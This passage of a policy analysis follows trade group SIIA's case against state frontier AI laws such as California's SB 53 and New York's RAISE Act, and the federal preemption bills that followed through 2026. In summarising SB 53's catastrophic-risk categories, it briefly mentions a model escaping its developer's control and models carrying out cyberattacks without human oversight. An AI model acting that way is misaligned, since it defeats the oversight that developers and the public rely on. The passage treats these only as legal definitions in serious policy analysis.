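Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Lekas responded on October 17 with an article under his own name, his fullest case against state frontier AI laws. He called SB 53 a vast improvement on SB 1047 but argued that such laws create false security, misuse scarce state resources, fragment the rules and cannot address national security.

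From SIIA's point of view, the improvement was large. SB 53 does not ban risky releases or require audits. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They may redact trade secrets if they explain the redaction and keep the original for five years. The redaction provision addresses a concern Mohr had raised with Congress that May.

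### False security

Lekas's false-security argument might suggest that SB 53 misses the main dangers of frontier models. For the most part it does not. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
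- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user

Large developers must also describe how they keep unreleased model weights from being stolen or altered, and how they manage risks from models they use only internally. So the law deals with misuse, loss of control and security.

But the law has gaps. If a criminal closely supervises a model during a cyberattack, the attack falls outside the second category because a human is overseeing it. Developers do not have to report a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident unless it leads to death or injury, or contributes to a catastrophe. By then the thief may have had the model for months. The law also lets each developer choose its own safety methods, and a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million,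 which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier.

SB 53 therefore does not make frontier models safe, but the obvious remedy is a stronger law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued from the safety side that "mere transparency is insufficient." SIIA had opposed audits in New York and liability in California, both attempts to go beyond transparency. It can fairly argue that those measures would have been too costly, but then it is awkward for it to complain that the law without them gives too little protection.

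### State resources and national security

Lekas argued in 2024 that frontier safety takes resources "that no state, even California, can muster." This is plausible if the state has to test models itself. SB 1047 came closer to needing that kind of expertise, because it would have created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. SB 53 leaves testing to developers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives their reports, and other agencies write annual reviews.

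Reading the reports still takes expertise. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, generally welcomed the New York and California laws but found it unclear what officials should do with the companies' risk reports. They also questioned whether the states had the capacity to enforce the rules. If no California official can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one, California's law loses part of its value, although journalists and outside researchers can still read what companies publish.

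National security is Lekas's strongest argument. The federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons scientists that California lacks. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought universal preemption was probably unnecessary, but they agreed that the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, partly for this reason. They compared model development to nuclear power, where Congress put safety expertise in a national agency.

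State reporting doesn't necessarily get in the way. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, lets companies redact material for national security, and lets California pass incident reports to federal officials. It also lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. A federal agency with its own reporting system could use California's reports or make them unnecessary.

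### New York and the patchwork

Lekas's warning about fragmentation was reasonable when he wrote it in October. California required disclosure, while the bill awaiting Hochul's signature would also have barred the release of some models. A developer could have complied fully with California's law and still been unable to release its model in New York.

Hochul then removed most of that conflict. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that she had replaced the original text with language almost identical to SB 53, as AI companies had been urging. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she said the original would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," which was close to the industry's own complaint. She signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and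 the final amendments on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The two laws now share their size thresholds, most key definitions and the core of the safety framework. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, sets out differences that remain:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
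| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Ownership disclosure | None | Large developers file a statement, renewed every two years |
| Power to add duties | Legislature only | A new state office can add reporting requirements |

New York also left out the whistleblower protections in SB 53, though its existing law may already cover some employees.

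People disagree about whether state frontier AI laws still form a patchwork. Wiley Rein's lawyers called the RAISE Act "another unique state standard," and the American Innovators Network, which speaks for startups, said in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that the Act added to a growing patchwork. Phillips-Robins and Singer thought the "overwhelming convergence" mattered more. They reported that similar transparency bills had appeared in Michigan and Utah, and concluded that the feared proliferation of conflicting frontier laws had not happened.

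They have the better argument so far. Suppose a developer learns on a Monday morning that its model has caused a reportable incident. New York requires a report by Thursday morning, and California requires one within 15 days. The developer can send similar reports to both states on Thursday. This adds some paperwork, but neither state forbids what the other requires. The risks are New York's power to add reporting duties and what other states do next. Lekas was right that states could fragment the rules, but here two large states adopted similar rules without Congress. Industry pressure, including SIIA's, probably helped.

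### Laws that reach beyond state borders

Lekas also objected that state frontier laws reach beyond the states that pass them. The May coalition had accused New York of trying to become a "de facto national regulator." Developers train a model once and release it nationally, so they can't easily build a separate version for New York.

This became much harder to argue on constitutional grounds after the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, including pigs raised in other states. Pork producers sued under the "dormant" Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly restricting interstate commerce even when Congress has passed no law. They admitted that California treated its own farmers the same way, but argued for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice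 control commerce elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that the Court rejected that rule and upheld the ban.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act likewise apply to both in-state and out-of-state developers, so their effects elsewhere do not automatically make them invalid. A company could still argue that the burden on interstate commerce is too great. The justices were deeply divided on that question, according to Paul, Weiss's *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant Commerce Clause*. That argument would be hard to make against a law that mainly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents.

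The political objection remains, because Texans do not vote for California's legislature and may reasonably dislike living under its AI rules. Congress has sometimes acted on such complaints. In 2016 it replaced Vermont's labeling rule for genetically modified food with a weaker national one. Fu and Phillips-Robins argued that this kind of intervention makes sense when the state's rule is badly flawed and likely to become the national standard. SB 53 may well become the national standard, but Lekas's own praise for it makes it harder to show that the law is badly flawed.

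### Public opinion and the powers left to states

Lekas also claimed that the public ranks catastrophic risk low among its concerns about AI. The polls that Gonzalez and colleagues cited in 2025 do not show how people rank a catastrophe against, say, losing a job. In a Pew survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and in a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 82 percent of voters favored a federal agency to regulate it. The second result counts partly against both sides, because it supports federal action over state action but also supports the new regulator that SIIA had opposed since 2023.

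The ranking is a weak reason to reject SB 53, even if Lekas is right about it. Most people seldom think about earthquakes, but California has strict building codes. Voters' priorities are a better guide to how much a state should spend on a risk than to whether a few very large companies should publish their safety plans.

Lekas wanted states to keep some role in AI policy. In 2024 he supported state laws against particular abuses, such as intimate deepfakes, and SIIA told state policymakers to concentrate on high-risk uses and misuse. States would also keep their ordinary laws against fraud and discrimination. This division suits harms with an identifiable victim and a culprit a state court can reach, but it does much less about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Lekas's approach would leave that risk to the federal government, which in October 2025 had no law requiring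 frontier developers to publish a safety plan.

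## The federal law they asked for, December 2025 to December 2026

On December 9, 2025, SIIA published its Federal AI Legislative Roadmap, a plan for the law it wanted Congress to pass. The Roadmap covers four areas: oversight of foundation models (general-purpose models that companies can adapt for many products), regulation of AI deployment (the use of AI for a particular job, such as screening applicants), regulatory harmonization, and support for innovation. Harmonization means replacing differing rules with consistent ones, and SIIA has included federal preemption in it since 2023.

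Giving foundation models their own area was a change of emphasis. SIIA's *Summary of Blueprint for Government Oversight and Regulation of AI* (2023) had only asked Congress to "explore targeted use-based rules" for general-purpose systems. But California had since passed SB 53, a law on frontier models, and SIIA could hardly ask Congress to displace it without proposing some federal oversight of the same models.

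The Roadmap's exception for state laws that treat all technologies alike would preserve, for example, a ban on deceptive advertising, which covers a company that lies about its chatbot as well as a dealer who lies about a car. That exception alone would not preserve SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Colorado's AI Act, which all single out AI, or the state laws on AI in election advertising that Lekas had praised in 2024.

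One problem with this test is that technology-neutral laws mostly punish harm after it has happened. A ban on job discrimination lets a rejected applicant sue if she learns that software treated her unfairly. Colorado's Act would also have made the employer assess the software every year and explain its decision to her, which would have helped her find out about the unfair treatment and use her right to sue.

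SIIA had reason to hope Congress would listen. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force co-chaired by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had recommended regulating AI sector by sector. Lekas endorsed that approach in a statement for SIIA and welcomed the task force's support for a consolidated federal framework. Obernolte later wrote the main House AI bills of 2026.

In early December 2025, Lekas testified to a House subcommittee on 19 bills about children's safety online. According to SIIA (2025), he spoke about the importance of preemption there too, and about the unintended consequences of letting individuals sue.

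### The executive order and the Colorado lawsuit

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws two days after SIIA published the Roadmap. The order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some funding from a federal broadband program, Broadband Breakfast reported. Governors, civil society groups and lawmakers of both parties objected to the order, and many questioned its legal basis, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

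Lekas welcomed the order but said that lasting preemption had to come from Congress. He was right about the law, because a president can't cancel a state law by order. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress had passed few statutes on AI. A later president could also revoke the order.

Even so, the order soon had an effect in Colorado. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block the state's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case against the law two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement entirely three days later. By June, state lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement bill, and Jung, a lawyer at the think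 tank TechFreedom, expected the governor to sign it.

Colorado was an easy target for a lawsuit, though, because its attorney general already wanted to revise the law and its legislature had already delayed it. A state committed to its law could defend it for years, leaving companies unsure of the outcome. SIIA had asked Colorado only to improve its law, and it wanted a national rule, which a lawsuit against one state could not provide.

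### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists seven areas they cover, including child protection, intellectual property, workforce development and preemption of certain state AI laws.

Much of the framework resembled what SIIA had wanted since 2023. Baker Donelson's *Emerging Federal AI Policy*, a law firm's guide, explains that the framework would create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. Existing regulators would oversee AI in their own sectors, with help from standards written by industry. The framework also recommends that Congress open federal datasets for training AI and set up "regulatory sandboxes," where companies can test products under relaxed rules.

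The framework would also protect developers from some lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework called for Congress to override state laws on developer liability. SIIA had objected to that kind of liability in New York.

The framework would not make developers buy copyright licenses for their training data. This fits SIIA's official position that Congress should leave copyright law alone, but it is better for SIIA's developer members than for its publishers. Publishers who want to be paid would have to win in court or negotiate with companies that might not need their permission.

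The framework was only a set of recommendations, and Bloomberg Government warned that a lack of consensus in Congress could doom it. Any bill would need some Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats were unlikely to give up state laws for a standard promoted mainly for its light requirements.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious attempt at a bipartisan deal on June 4, when they released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan wrote that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity partly persuaded her.

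Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would still let them regulate how people use or deploy the models. Trahan's office said the draft would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards.

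Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defines much as SB 53 does. They would have to explain how they protect unreleased model weights, respond to safety incidents and manage the risks of models they use internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covers whistleblower protection and independent organizations that would verify developers' safety work.

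The penalties would be much larger than California's. A developer that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day, while California's maximum is $1 million for each violation. A developer that went 30 days without publishing a framework could owe $30 million.

The draft would settle only part of what the Roadmap covers. It provides for federal oversight of foundation models and a single rule for developing them, but it leaves state laws on deployment in place. An education company that uses AI to grade essays could still face different rules in each state. Only a few of SIIA's members train frontier models, and many more sell software, data or educational products. The draft would therefore help SIIA's largest members much more than the rest.

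Three years is also a short time for a company planning its compliance. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, states could have started regulating model development again at the end of 2029. Lekas had called for lasting preemption. The draft would have provided something closer to a long pause, though Congress could have renewed it.

The draft would also override AB 2013, a California law that makes developers post high-level summaries of their training data. This would help the developers Mohr represents, and he had warned Congress against requiring detailed disclosure. But publishers would lose a possible source of evidence about whether a developer used their books. AB 2013 requires much less than the detailed lists Mohr objected to, so his trade secret argument is a weaker reason to override it.

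### What states would lose

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum protections into a federal maximum. His group had already bought ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Later in June, state lawmakers sent Congress a letter opposing the draft, StateScoop reported in *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

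The critics are concerned partly about timing. If a federal law overrode SB 53 on the day the president signed it, but the Commerce Department then needed 18 months to write rules and hire staff, developers would have no working state or federal duty to report incidents during that time.

SIIA answers that it wants federal oversight together with preemption, and that states would keep their technology-neutral laws. This is a good answer to the charge that SIIA wants no rules, but it doesn't address the 18 months, because a ban on fraud or discrimination doesn't require a developer to report that a model has escaped its control.

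Congress could fix the timing without giving up preemption. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, proposed that the next version of the bill keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. SIIA would lose little by accepting this, since its members already have to comply with SB 53 and would get a permanent national rule after one more year of the same duties.

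The critics were less convincing when they suggested that the draft gave the public little in exchange. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." The draft arguably passes that test on frontier safety, since its main duties resemble California's and its penalties are larger. He also said states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection, but the draft would preempt only laws on developing models. Most child safety laws govern how products interact with their users, so they would probably survive. But Lekas had asked Congress for preemption in the children's bills too, so states could still lose some of those protections through a different law.

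### A federal testing body

Steinhauser also said the draft did not do enough to keep Americans safe from advanced AI, though he praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. SIIA's main answer to such concerns has been federal testing.

In 2024 SIIA endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have formally established the US AI Safety Institute. Lekas called this "a necessary step towards maintaining U.S. leadership" in AI safety and security. He also backed bills to create government testbeds and develop better standards for evaluating AI. The institute already existed, but no law required it to, so a later administration could close or neglect it.

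Congress did not pass the bill. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in February 2026 Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced a new version. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements published by Young's office, includes one from Lekas. He wrote that NIST, where CAISI is housed, was "uniquely positioned" to develop guidance and benchmarks and had the expertise to assess national security risks. He also complained that it lacked the resources of the UK AI Security Institute, which he said had ten times the staff and funding.

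That comparison is a good argument for more money. If the federal government is to take over frontier safety because states lack the expertise, it needs that expertise itself. Lekas has consistently supported this. He backed the institute under Biden and CAISI under Trump, and he asked Congress to fund the government's AI expertise as early as 2023.

Carson and Steinhauser endorsed the same bill. They and Lekas agree that the government should be able to test advanced models, but they disagree about what it should be able to do with the results. Lekas listed guidance, benchmarks, testbeds, research and international cooperation as benefits. If CAISI's tests showed that an unreleased model could shut down a power grid, CAISI could warn the developer, and most developers would probably listen. But better benchmarks would not stop a developer who ignored the warning from releasing the model.

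SIIA could reply that a government shouldn't ban models over a risk it can't measure. That is a sensible reason to build CAISI first but a weaker reason to stop there, because a power to act on CAISI's findings would become more useful as CAISI got better at finding dangerous models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its requirements grow with the size of the developer. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among them. According to BillTrack50, the very largest developers would also face ongoing assessments by licensed verification organizations.

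The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, which would give developers some protection too. The Institute for Law & AI had complained that the government was using legal powers never designed for frontier AI, without due process for the affected company.

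The bill would give SIIA some of the preemption it wanted, along with several things it had opposed:

| | SIIA's position | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| State rules for frontier developers | Congress should override them | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Technology-neutral state laws | Keep them | Keeps state consumer protection |
| Independent audits | Opposed them in New York in 2025 | Requires them |
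| New regulator | Opposed one in 2023 | Creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Government checks on release | Opposed them in New York in 2025 | Allows emergency orders against dangerous models |

SIIA might object less to a new office inside the Commerce Department than to the separate agency it opposed in 2023. But the audits, which SB 53 does not require, would be a significant expense. A developer could reasonably prefer the state laws it complains about to the federal law that would replace them.

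Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying* quoted nine organizations praising the bill, but not SIIA. SIIA's absence is weak evidence of its opinion, since Trahan's office chose whom to quote. But the list does show how much the politics had changed. Encode, which had fought SIIA over the RAISE Act, called the new bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft, and a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere.

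### After the midterm elections

The bill moved further from SIIA's position after Democrats won the House in November. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version that would change the bill's preemption into a federal floor that states could exceed. Targeted News Service reported that the full text would follow.

If the federal law set only a floor, a developer would have to meet its requirements and also any stricter ones in California or New York. This would be the worst version for SIIA, because developers would face the audits without getting a single set of rules. It might still reduce some duplication if other states, as California did in SB 53, accepted a sufficiently strict federal reporting standard.

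The industry's economic case for a single rulebook is inconclusive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. So the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

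States and cities kept legislating. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite CCIA's request for a veto. In New York City, SIIA led a coalition letter on a City Council hearing about AI legislation, which CCIA posted on October 5 as *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing*. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bind cities as well as states, but only on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so it would not stop the Council from regulating how landlords or employers use AI.

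By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor any other law with the national rules SIIA wanted. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, this time in a House with a Democratic majority.
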